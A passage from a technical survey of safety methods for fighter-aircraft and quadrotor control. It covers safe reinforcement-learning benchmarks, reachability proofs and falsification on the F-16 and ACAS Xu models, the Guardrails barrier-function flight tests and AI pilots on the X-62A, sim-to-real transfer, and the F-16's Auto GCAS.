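SSM stabilized the F-16 most often and had the highest precision. EFPPO and RAC, another method based on reachability, came closest to SSM's stabilization rate but misclassified more unsafe starting states as safe. CAL, a multiplier method that limits only the average violation, made that mistake most often. These results, from a different laboratory, partly confirm the 2023 ranking. EFPPO again did well, and a multiplier method again did badly, though with a different weakness. Li and colleagues tested each method at its best point in training, which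 probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that they cannot bound the error in a trained network's safety estimate. They show that if the error never exceeds ε, the only unsafe states the network can mistake for safe ones are those whose true value lies between 0 and ε. On the scale of the 2023 corridor, an error of 0.1 would amount to 20 ft of altitude or 5 ft of sideways position.

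On Safety-Gymnasium's HalfCheetah speed task, SSM earned an average reward of 2,754 at an average cost of 0.0 over five training runs. RAC averaged 5,014, but two of its five controllers broke the speed limit at almost every step, raising its average cost to 392. SSM stands out on this task for learning quickly and hardly ever exceeding the limit, rather than for its reward. OmniSafe's multiplier controller earned 2,838 at a cost of 8.1, but it needed ten million training steps, compared with one million for SSM.

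### Training and testing on the same simulator

The corridor and FixedWing controllers of 2023 and 2024 were tested with the same aerodynamic coefficients used in training, and Pan and colleagues kept the FixedWing settings. The scores can therefore be used to rank methods on one model of the aircraft, but not to judge whether that ranking, let alone a safety rate of 82%, would hold if the model were wrong.

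There is reason to doubt that a trained corridor controller would stay safe under similar stress. Beirami and Islam's plain throttle controller failed eight of its 20 runs at their hardest stress level, and the corridor leaves much less room for error than a speed target. Anyone with a trained corridor controller could run a similar test with AeroBench's alternative aerodynamic model and coefficient ranges, without building a new simulator.

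An 18% failure rate on the unmodified model is also hard to interpret as a risk in real flight, because the starting states come from rough ranges that nobody matched to the situations F-16 pilots face.

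## Proofs and failure searches on the F-16 model

A safety rate comes from a sample of starting states, so even if every sampled run is safe, a run from a state in between could still end in a crash. A proof covers all of the infinitely many states in a range. Falsification instead uses an automated search to find a single simulated run that breaks the requirement. On the F-16 model, falsification tools find crashes within a few hundred simulations, but nobody seems to have published a proof that the full recovery works over a range of starting states.

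### How a proof covers every run

The cart on a rail shows how such a proof works. Suppose the cart starts between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 at a speed between 0.7 and 0.8, with the wall at p = 1, and brakes as hard as it can until it stops. *Reachability analysis* calculates the range of states the cart could reach from all of these starts at once. After 0.1 seconds, its speed is between 0.6 and 0.7 and its position is between 0.565 and 0.675. After seven more steps, the cart has stopped no further than p = 0.92 from any of these starts, so eight short calculations are enough to prove that it won't hit the wall.

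The boxes are slightly too big. The one after the first step includes a cart at 0.675 with a speed of 0.6. No run produces this state, because a cart that has slowed to 0.6 started at 0.7 and is at 0.665 at most. This excess matters only if a box touches the wall. The proof then fails even if no run would crash, so the failure does not show that anything is wrong with the controller. The excess also tends to grow, because each step carries unreachable states forward. Tools limit it by using shapes that fit more closely than boxes or by cutting the starting range into smaller pieces.

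### Why the F-16 model is hard to enclose

Splitting each variable's range into pieces works well for the cart, which has two variables. The F-16 model has 16, so splitting every range in half gives 65,536 boxes, and splitting every range into ten gives 10¹⁶.

The look-up tables cause a different problem. Many tools use the derivatives of the equations to bound the error in each step, but in an interpolated table the derivatives jump at every entry, so the tool has to split the box there or accept a looser bound. AeroBench's polynomial version removes these kinks from the aerodynamics but not from the engine. Heidlauf and colleagues also point out a kink at about 36,000 ft, where air temperature, which affects engine performance, stops falling steadily and becomes nearly constant.

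The recovery also switches from rolling to pulling up once the wings are level. If a box contains some aircraft that are already level and others still rolling, the tool must follow both groups, and each may split again at the next switch.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest for verification tools, has a category for proofs about nonlinear systems, which had five tools and seven problems in 2025 (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) may have the closest result for a fighter aircraft. It bounds the motion of an F-18 model with seven variables and polynomial equations, from a large starting set that includes angles of attack up to 25 degrees either side of trim. Altitude is not one of the variables, so the result can't show whether the aircraft would hit the ground.

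Two related papers bound the equations themselves when part of them is unknown. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) uses data from a single run and what engineers already know about the system to bound how it can behave. *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (2021) applies this approach to the F-16 simulator, treating the effect of the controls as unknown. The bounds were tight, but they depend on an assumed limit on how sharply the unknown forces can change, and may miss real behaviour if that limit is wrong.

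*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) gives a statistical guarantee on the F-16 ground-collision simulator. A neural network predicts the aircraft's altitude, and conformal prediction sets the error margin, as in Beirami and Islam's throttle filter. The margin holds only for a chosen share of runs, and only if new runs resemble the ones used to set it.

### The yearly search for a crash

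ARCH-COMP also has a falsification category, and AeroBench's dive recovery is one of its tasks. The rules were the same in both recent contests, which Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, and Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe. The aircraft's altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. The tools may vary only three starting values:

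| Starting value | Range |
|---|---|
| Roll | 36 to 51 degrees |
| Pitch | 72 to 63 degrees nose-down |
| Yaw | −67.5 to −22.5 degrees |

Nothing else changes during the run, so a tool only has to search a three-dimensional box. Most tools look for starting conditions that reduce the margin by which a run meets the requirement, here the lowest altitude. Each tool gets ten attempts, normally with at most 1,500 simulations each.

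Seven tools entered in 2025: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, FReaK and Ψ-TaLiRo. In 2026 FReaK dropped out, and two newcomers joined: CRLFal, which searches by reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro, which asks a large language model to suggest inputs. Each year's main results table has four entries for the F-16, and all four found a crash in every attempt:

| Contest | Average simulations needed, fastest entry to slowest |
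|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0, 123.0, 171.9, 388.5 |
| 2026 | 45.9, 123.0, 147.0, 388.5 |

The 123.0 is Ψ-TaLiRo's, whose team carried its 2025 results over to 2026. The 1.0 is probably FReaK's, since both disappeared from the results at the same time. It is little evidence of how well that tool searches, because the first simulation happened to end in a crash, before there were any results to guide the search.

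Ψ-TaLiRo's result gives a rough idea of how rare the crashes are. The tool tries 100 starts before its guided search begins, and it needed a median of 125 simulations to find a crash, so in at least half of its attempts none of those 100 starts led to a crash. If it picks them at random, probably less than 2% of the box leads to a crash, and a researcher who tested 20 random starts would most likely see none.

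Ψ-TaLiRo also includes a method called Part-X, which estimates what fraction of the starting range leads to failure. On the F-16, Part-X found no crash in ten attempts, although the other searches all did. Its lower and upper 95% bounds on the failure fraction were both zero. On a car-gearbox task, it also reported bounds of zero, even though it had found failures in all ten attempts. An upper bound of zero from Part-X is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

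The organizers reran most of the submitted failures, but their checking program did not support the F-16 in either year. More importantly, the contest fixes the altitude and speed at which the recovery begins, so a crash may only mean that the recovery started too late, perhaps from a state in which no maneuver could have saved the aircraft.

### A proof attempt on ACAS Xu

Researchers have made more progress with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because they can study it with a much simpler model of flight. Once a second, the system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a table, then compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. The system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

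Most earlier proofs concerned a single output, for example that a network advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move and what the system advises next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so that they could simply run the network on every possible input, and they worked backwards from the collisions:

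1. Divide all collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart, into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones where the advice would have led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

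If every set runs out of earlier states, no encounter can end in a collision. If a set reaches the outer limit, it gives a possible collision course, which Bak and Tran then replayed with the original, unrounded system.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, the attempt to prove safety at all speeds usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened in the original system. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

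The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 ft per second each close 2,400 ft between checks. The collision zone is 1,000 ft across, so they could cross it between checks without the collision being detected. Bak and Tran note that a more conservative calculation could cover the time between checks. They found a collision in the original system at 964 ft per second, just below the proved range.

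They also measured how often random testing would have found a collision, by running 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. Someone who ran only one batch would almost certainly have concluded that the system was safe in these encounters.

A year later, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into a set of benchmarks and offered AeroBench's F-16 as an alternative to the simple flight model. Sheikhi and Bak thought full verification was beyond the tools of the time, even with the simple model and an intruder that never turns.

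A proof can also fail because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) studies networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, and its proofs had to assume tighter limits on acceleration than the system's designers did. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) accounts for probabilities and guarantees that the chance of a near collision in its model is below 0.0605. That bound of about 6% is too high to be reassuring, though the true chance may be much lower.

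### Learned certificates for large systems

Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate the worst future safety margin from each state. The network can replace the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Its estimates label each state safe or unsafe, as a certificate would, but the accuracy of those labels depends on how well the network was trained.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They train the network backwards from the end of the task, one time interval at a time, and freeze each interval before training the preceding one. To find the best action in a state, they set each control to its upper and lower limit in turn and compare the estimated values of the states that follow. They do the same for disturbances but pick the worst one.

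They tested the method on a network problem with 80 state variables, chosen because its exact solution is known. The method wrongly classified as favourable 2.1% of the states where the true answer was unfavourable. An earlier neural method did equally well, and a reinforcement-learning method got 25.6% of these states wrong. The problem has an exact solution because it breaks down into simpler parts, so success on it does not mean the method could handle the F-16's 16 interdependent variables.

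These values are estimates. Feng and colleagues report a "verified volume" for some tasks, based on a statistical test showing with very high confidence that at most 1% of the states in that volume lead to a violation. In a task where two cars meet at a bottleneck, they verified 100% of the starting states of interest, yet 286 of 100,000 test runs from those states failed. These failures are within the 1% limit, but a proof that every state was safe would have ruled them out.

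*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) trains a network to learn values in advance, then uses a separate certification step, fast enough to run in real time, to determine which states to trust. This separation provides a better basis for a safety claim because an error in the network does not necessarily cause an error in the certificate.

### From the equations to the aircraft

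Even a complete proof for AeroBench would cover only its equations and the stated starting states. It would not show that a real F-16 obeys those equations, which leave out sensor delay and slow control surfaces. Engineers can add a disturbance to the equations and prove safety for every disturbance up to some limit, but they must still check whether real disturbances stay within that limit. Feng and colleagues report an encouraging but limited test of this approach, with one small remote-controlled car on one track. They allowed for disturbances when they trained the car's safety filter, and the car drove ten laps without a collision despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Without the filter, it had three collisions in its first lap.

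Defenders of formal verification reply that it finds design faults early enough to investigate before flight, and the ACAS Xu results support this. Earlier simulations with imperfect sensing and control had estimated a near-collision chance of about 1 in 10,000, but it was unclear whether the errors or the design was responsible. Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensing and control, so the fault had to be in the system itself. They suspect that one collision came from a sudden jump in the network's input, where the angle to the intruder wraps around from −180 to 180 degrees. In another, a slow aircraft began its turn too late. They suggest extending the system's range to fix this, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

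## Flight tests: safety methods on real aircraft

Engineers have to fly a real F-16 to find out how closely it behaves like the model. They mainly use the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, modified so that experimental software can fly it. Since late 2022, it has flown with software pilots trained by machine learning and with a safety filter that has a mathematical guarantee. This software did not come from the benchmark tasks, so its flights neither confirm nor refute any benchmark score, but they show what can change when software designed on a model controls the real aircraft.

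### A filter that blends two commands

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the Guardrails filter and its September 2024 flight tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. To their knowledge, Guardrails was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A *control barrier function* assigns each state a number that is zero or positive inside a control-invariant set and negative outside it. A controller keeps the machine safe by never letting this number fall below zero.

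Nobody can write down such a function for an aircraft with realistic control limits, so Guardrails computes its value in flight from a prepared backup maneuver. The backup is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The filter repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it began the backup turn now.
2. It finds h, the smallest margin between that path and any limit. If the path crosses a limit, h is negative.
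3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight λ.

The formulas for the last step are

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

Here a positive h means safe, the reverse of So and Fan's convention. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies almost as usual. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies the backup turn, which just avoids the limit. The turn must also be complete by the end of the prediction, because the aircraft is then flying level and away from the boundary, so it can continue safely.

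Suppose an aircraft at 600 ft per second flies straight towards a *geofence*, a line on the map that it must not cross. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank takes 2 g and has a radius of

V² / (g · tan 60°) ≈ 6,450 ft

The aircraft gets 6,450 ft closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it, so from 10,000 ft away it would clear the fence by 3,550 ft. Singletary and colleagues give no value for β, so let it be 0.001 per foot. Let the pilot command no roll and the backup command 30 degrees per second:

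| Distance to fence | Margin h | λ | Blended roll command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ft | 3,550 ft | 0.03 | 0.9° per second |
| 8,000 ft | 1,550 ft | 0.21 | 6° per second |
| 7,000 ft | 550 ft | 0.58 | 17° per second |
| 6,450 ft | 0 ft | 1.00 | 30° per second |

This leaves out the time the aircraft needs to roll into the turn, which the real filter includes in its prediction. It also assumes the aircraft is still flying straight at each distance. In practice, the early, gentle commands would already have started to turn it, so the situation in the last row would be rare.

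The filters that Kim and colleagues compared either switch to the backup or search for the smallest safe correction. Switching is abrupt. The search requires calculating how h changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation for models with many variables. Blending needs only the value of h, and the pilot keeps some control until the aircraft reaches the limit. However, blending usually changes the pilot's command more than safety requires.

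The group had flown the same kind of filter on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The quadrotor braked to a stop from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

### Fourteen tests against a pilot

Guardrails flew on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points (separate trials within a flight). A human pilot was at the controls throughout, with instructions to try to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points.

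In the first test described, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard on the stick to demand much more. The filter clipped the commands to this range and did not need a backup maneuver for this limit. The measured load factor still overshot the range by fractions of a g.

The overshoot occurred because Singletary and colleagues had assumed in their model that the load factor approaches its commanded value smoothly and never passes it, whereas the aircraft's real response is more complicated. They could have prevented it by cutting off the commands a little earlier or by modelling the response in more detail. Under a rule that forbids even brief violations, these runs would count as failures. The overshoot was harmless because 4 g was an arbitrary test limit, far below the 9 g that AeroBench allows.

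In the altitude test, the filter enforced a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The pilot started just under 21,000 ft and tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When he steered away from a limit, λ fell quickly, giving him more control.

But while the pilot was pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it neared the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away, then λ fell and the pilot's command brought it back. The team decided against a stronger filter response, which would have reduced the bobbing but taken more control from the pilot. The filter also intervened relatively far from the floor, which Singletary and colleagues list as a limitation.

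The geofence tests were harder because the filter had to coordinate roll and load factor. In one test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from his, and the aircraft banked until it was flying along the fence. For roughly the next 25 seconds he tried to roll towards the fence, but with λ close to 1, the filter reduced his commands to small movements and the aircraft held its course.

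Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended towards the floor and the fence together, and the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, so avoiding both the fence and the floor took almost all of the 4 g allowed. The pilot then turned away, regained control, and turned hard towards the fence again with the nose down. The filter again kept the aircraft out of the forbidden area while letting him pull up from the floor. In the longest test, he repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor, but the load factor again slightly exceeded its limit.

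### Why a simple model was enough

Guardrails predicts the aircraft's path with eight state variables: roll, pitch, yaw, north position, east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. It treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, angle of attack and sideslip. AeroBench is much more detailed, with 16 variables and wind-tunnel data.

The simple model worked because the filter commanded only a roll rate and a load factor, and the X-62A's existing flight control software moved the control surfaces to achieve them. That software already compensates for most of what the simple model leaves out. The model therefore mainly had to represent how quickly the aircraft carries out a command, and the overshoot occurred where the filter's estimate of that response time was wrong.

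So and Fan's corridor controller also leaves the control surfaces to an inner layer. The flights support that design choice but not the controller itself, which has no allowance for model error. Guardrails has no explicit allowance either, but it recomputes its prediction from the aircraft's measured state throughout the flight and begins to correct well before the limit. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that its formal guarantee still applies only to the model.

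The filter does not control airspeed, an omission from the model that could matter more in other conditions. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A slower aircraft turns more tightly, which helps at a fence, but if it flies too slowly, its wings cannot produce enough lift for a steep level turn. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

The tests were also more forgiving than real use would be. The floor was set in software at more than three miles above sea level, and the fence was a line on a map, so if the filter had failed, the aircraft would have crossed them without hitting anything. This is the right way to test an unproven filter, but it means that nobody has tried Guardrails near terrain, where errors in the map or the measured altitude would matter too. Fourteen successes are too few to rule out a considerable failure rate.

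An earlier simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), used a quite different filter to keep an aircraft away from both a geofence and another aircraft. Its team shared two members with the Guardrails team. The filter used seven state variables and also controlled acceleration along the flight path. At each moment, it looked for the safe command closest to the autopilot's command. The team tested it on a simple aircraft model and on a more detailed one.

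Molnar and colleagues' guarantee assumed that the aircraft could carry out any command, however extreme. They tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in their simulations, but could not prove that it always would. Guardrails removed that weakness because its predicted backup turn respects the aircraft's limits. In exchange, the version that flew did not avoid other aircraft or control speed. The filter flown in September 2024 used a different method on an easier set of tasks, so success in that year's simulations was not evidence that it would work.

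Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this kind of research into safety products for robots, and so has a commercial interest in the result. The paper's graphs of measured flight data clearly show the overshoots and the bobbing. But the paper omits the exact backup controller, so another team could not rebuild the filter from it. It also presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and human pilots, although these tests used only a human pilot.

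### Learned pilots in the same aircraft

Before Guardrails, AI pilots had already flown the X-62A in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's task was *dogfighting*, or close-range air combat. In a 2020 simulator contest, the winning AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that took part. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers flew their software on the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022. By September 2023, AI pilots were flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

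The developers trained these pilots by reinforcement learning. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies, describes a league in which the best controllers face increasingly strong opponents in millions of simulated fights a day. The learned pilots controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search, so the aircraft's flight-control computer still moved the control surfaces.

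At first the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Programme manager Ryan Hefron told reporters that the developers added one before the real flights (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The corridor task by So and Fan also lacks such a rule.

Shield AI tested its software first in detailed simulations, then on the aircraft's computers on the ground, and finally in flight. In flight, the AI had to stay above 10,000 ft and at least 1,000 ft from other aircraft. Shield AI describes its safety goal as "near-zero" violations rather than zero. The company also expected the AI to win more than 90% of the fights in which it attacked and lose fewer than 10% of those in which it defended.

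Hefron said the first flights had no major problems but showed some differences from simulation, which he had expected. DARPA did not publish the size of those differences. In one example from Shield AI, test pilots found that its AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and they suggested tying its closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests. This suggests a fault in the training goals as much as in the simulated physics, since the AI was flying in a way its training had rewarded.

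### Changing software and constant supervision

The teams changed the software throughout the programme. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, engineers could swap one AI pilot for another in minutes, and one team revised its AI with new flight data and flew it again within hours.

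Fast revision is useful for finding and fixing faults, but it makes the 21 flights hard to use as evidence of safety because they did not all test the same controller. A flight without problems is evidence only for the version that flew, and a later revision could introduce a new fault.

The aircraft also had two layers of protection that did not depend on the AI. The first was a crew of safety pilots who could switch the AI off, though Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The second was an automatic system that dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that this protection was why the flights counted as low risk, meaning no riskier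 than ordinary F-16 flying.

The automatic system is itself a switching safety filter, so the flights' safety record reflects the combined work of the AI, the automatic system and the crew. Judging the AI alone would require knowing how often the automatic system stepped in, but Kohler's account covers only the pilots' safety switch. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Defense Department carefully described the team's methods for training and testing compliance with safety rules as coming "in advance of formal verification methods".

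The learned pilots also did not have to find the opposing aircraft with radar or cameras, as they would in combat, because it sent them its own state, according to Search. That began to change in April 2026. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes tests in which an AI steered the X-62A towards another aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. The AI made 27 such interceptions in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. A parallel programme tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but Kohler gives no results for them.

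### Training for a range of aircraft

Have Remy, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, mainly studied transfer from simulation. The AI had to dodge simulated missiles while flying the real X-62A. Aerospace America reports that the team trained dozens of controllers with domain randomization, moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators, and tested at least five in about half a dozen flights. The project therefore provides evidence about domain randomization but not about So and colleagues' reach-avoid method, which cannot use domain randomization.

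Most of the maneuvers looked as the crew expected. In one case, though, to go left, the AI banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. The load factor became negative and the crew floated up from their seats. Such a maneuver can be good for avoiding a missile, and a score that counts only hits and misses would not register it. The crew took over whenever the AI exceeded safety limits.

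After more than 100 test points, Lockheed Martin described the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer", according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Air Force participants agreed that the method worked. They were judging whether the AI flew as it had in simulation, not whether it escaped the missiles, since some were impossible to avoid. Without published figures for the difference between simulated and real flight, outsiders cannot tell how closely the two matched.

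A study of a fixed-wing interceptor, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, gives more detail on how transfer fails. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that randomizing the simulator by up to 30% helped, but three mismatches had little to do with aerodynamics:

- The controller had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, and in early flights it arrived only 10 to 20 times a second.
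- One of its inputs was the time since the start of the run. Real flights lasted longer than training runs, and once this number passed the range seen in training, the controller behaved unpredictably.
- Training runs ended when the aircraft reached its target. In real flight the aircraft kept going, and in three of six approaches to a stationary virtual target it turned back with an aggressive maneuver.

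The last problem is the weakness of reach-avoid tasks in physical form, since an aircraft in flight cannot stop on arrival.

### The same controllers in simulation and on a quadrotor

Fighter programmes rarely publish matched results from simulation and flight. Quadrotors are cheap enough for researchers to fly the same controller many times. The safe-control benchmark *safe-control-gym* (2021) includes simulated quadrotors, and *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition based on it. Teams wrote software to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, through a series of gates without hitting anything. The organizers then ran the same code on a real Crazyflie.

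The simulator includes the Crazyflie's own control software. Seven test controllers each flew the real quadrotor 30 times to check how closely the simulator matched real flight. The real and simulated paths, which ranged from less than 2 to more than 10 metres long, differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. A motion-capture system in the room measured the quadrotor's position, so the quadrotor did not have to rely on its own sensors for this.

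Timing transferred less well. The third-placed team took 11.6 to 12.5 seconds in the two hardest simulated levels and 15.9 seconds in the real flight, although it still completed the course. The second-placed team was also slower in reality and suspected that heavy computation and radio delays had kept its controller from updating as often as planned. The simulator didn't limit computation time, so a slow program could do well in simulation but lose its advantage in real flight.

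A simulated safety score can also be misleading before any hardware is involved. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that safe-control-gym replaces the starting ranges a user sets for its quadrotors without warning. With the default ranges, about a third of runs in the two-dimensional version and two thirds in the three-dimensional version begin outside the permitted angles, so a controller would get a poor safety rate for violations that happened before it acted.

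Small errors matter most for filters that let a machine go right up to a limit. In a simulation from Rahmadiansah's *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a filter kept an idealized quadrotor between 0 and 1 millimetre outside the required separation from obstacles. Real flight is less exact, as the Crazyflie's 5 centimetres show, so the required separation has to include a margin for error, as Rahmadiansah's does. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor flying down a hallway full of obstacles slightly crossed the filter's internal limit, which the researchers attribute partly to modelling errors. It still met all the original safety constraints because the internal limit was stricter.

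The most direct comparison of safety rates comes from Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*. They trained controllers to imitate an expert program that steers around obstacles. A careful expert seldom gets close to an obstacle, so its demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover when the imitator's mistakes lead there. To provide more, they simulated many possible futures to find the disturbance that would push the machine towards danger, added it to the expert's commands during the demonstrations, and recorded how the expert corrected for it.

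In simulation, the plain imitator was safe in 41% of runs and the one trained with disturbances in 73%. On a real Crazyflie, the plain imitator's safety rate fell to 25%, while the other's stayed about the same. Simulation thus correctly predicted which controller would be safer in flight, but it predicted the safety rate well only for the one trained with disturbances. Results from one quadrotor can't establish a general rule, but both controllers used the same simulator and hardware, so the difference in transfer must have come largely from their training.

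## The service record of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system

US Air Force F-16s have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. It is a safety filter that replaces the pilot's command with a prepared recovery, whereas Guardrails blends the two. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed Auto GCAS to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates too long on a target.

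### From terrain map to pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and the inertial navigation system locate the aircraft on this map. NASA's project manager, Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, sets out the steps that follow:

1. The software collects the terrain heights in a fan-shaped or circular area of the map.
2. It groups them by distance from the aircraft and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the terrain.
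3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull-up and a climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
4. It compares this path with the terrain profile.

The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with the profile. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot starts the recovery the instant the path touches the profile. It keeps pulling up until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

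Keeping only the highest points simplifies the comparison, but it also treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead. A wide scan could therefore trigger a recovery while the pilot is flying safely along a valley, but a narrow scan could miss a ridge the aircraft is turning towards.

Pilots see converging arrows on the display and hear a warning before the system takes over. They can pull harder than 5 g, override the recovery, or switch the system off.

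### Acting at the last moment

The test team measured how close the aircraft was to crashing by its *available reaction time*, the longest the recovery could be delayed without the aircraft hitting the ground. Amy Burns, AFRL's program manager, told Air Force Magazine that pilots in tests did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds. The designers therefore set Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain, when a pilot can no longer recover unaided but the autopilot still can.

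A fixed altitude would not work as well, because the height an aircraft loses in a given time depends on its speed and dive angle. Over flat ground, a recovery with t seconds to spare clears the surface by

V · sin(dive angle) · t

At 540 ft per second, the starting speed in most of AeroBench's recovery cases, this gives:

| Dive angle | Clearance at 0.25 s | Clearance at 0.8 s | Clearance at 1.5 s |
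|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 23 ft | 75 ft | 141 ft |
| 72° | 128 ft | 411 ft | 770 ft |

An altitude limit high enough to allow recovery from a steep dive would constantly interrupt a pilot flying low and level. The F-22 program accepted a version of this compromise by keeping the automatic recovery but replacing the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system should maneuver only when it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives the Air Force's definitions. A recovery must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or make the aircraft lose controlled flight. Pilots must also be able to fly at low level, attack ground targets and fly in close formation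 without interruption.

This order makes sense given the F-16's earlier warning systems. The Air Force had already installed six, and according to Burns, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Many warnings also came too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. An automatic pull-up at the wrong moment is worse than an annoying warning because it could make the aircraft hit another one nearby.

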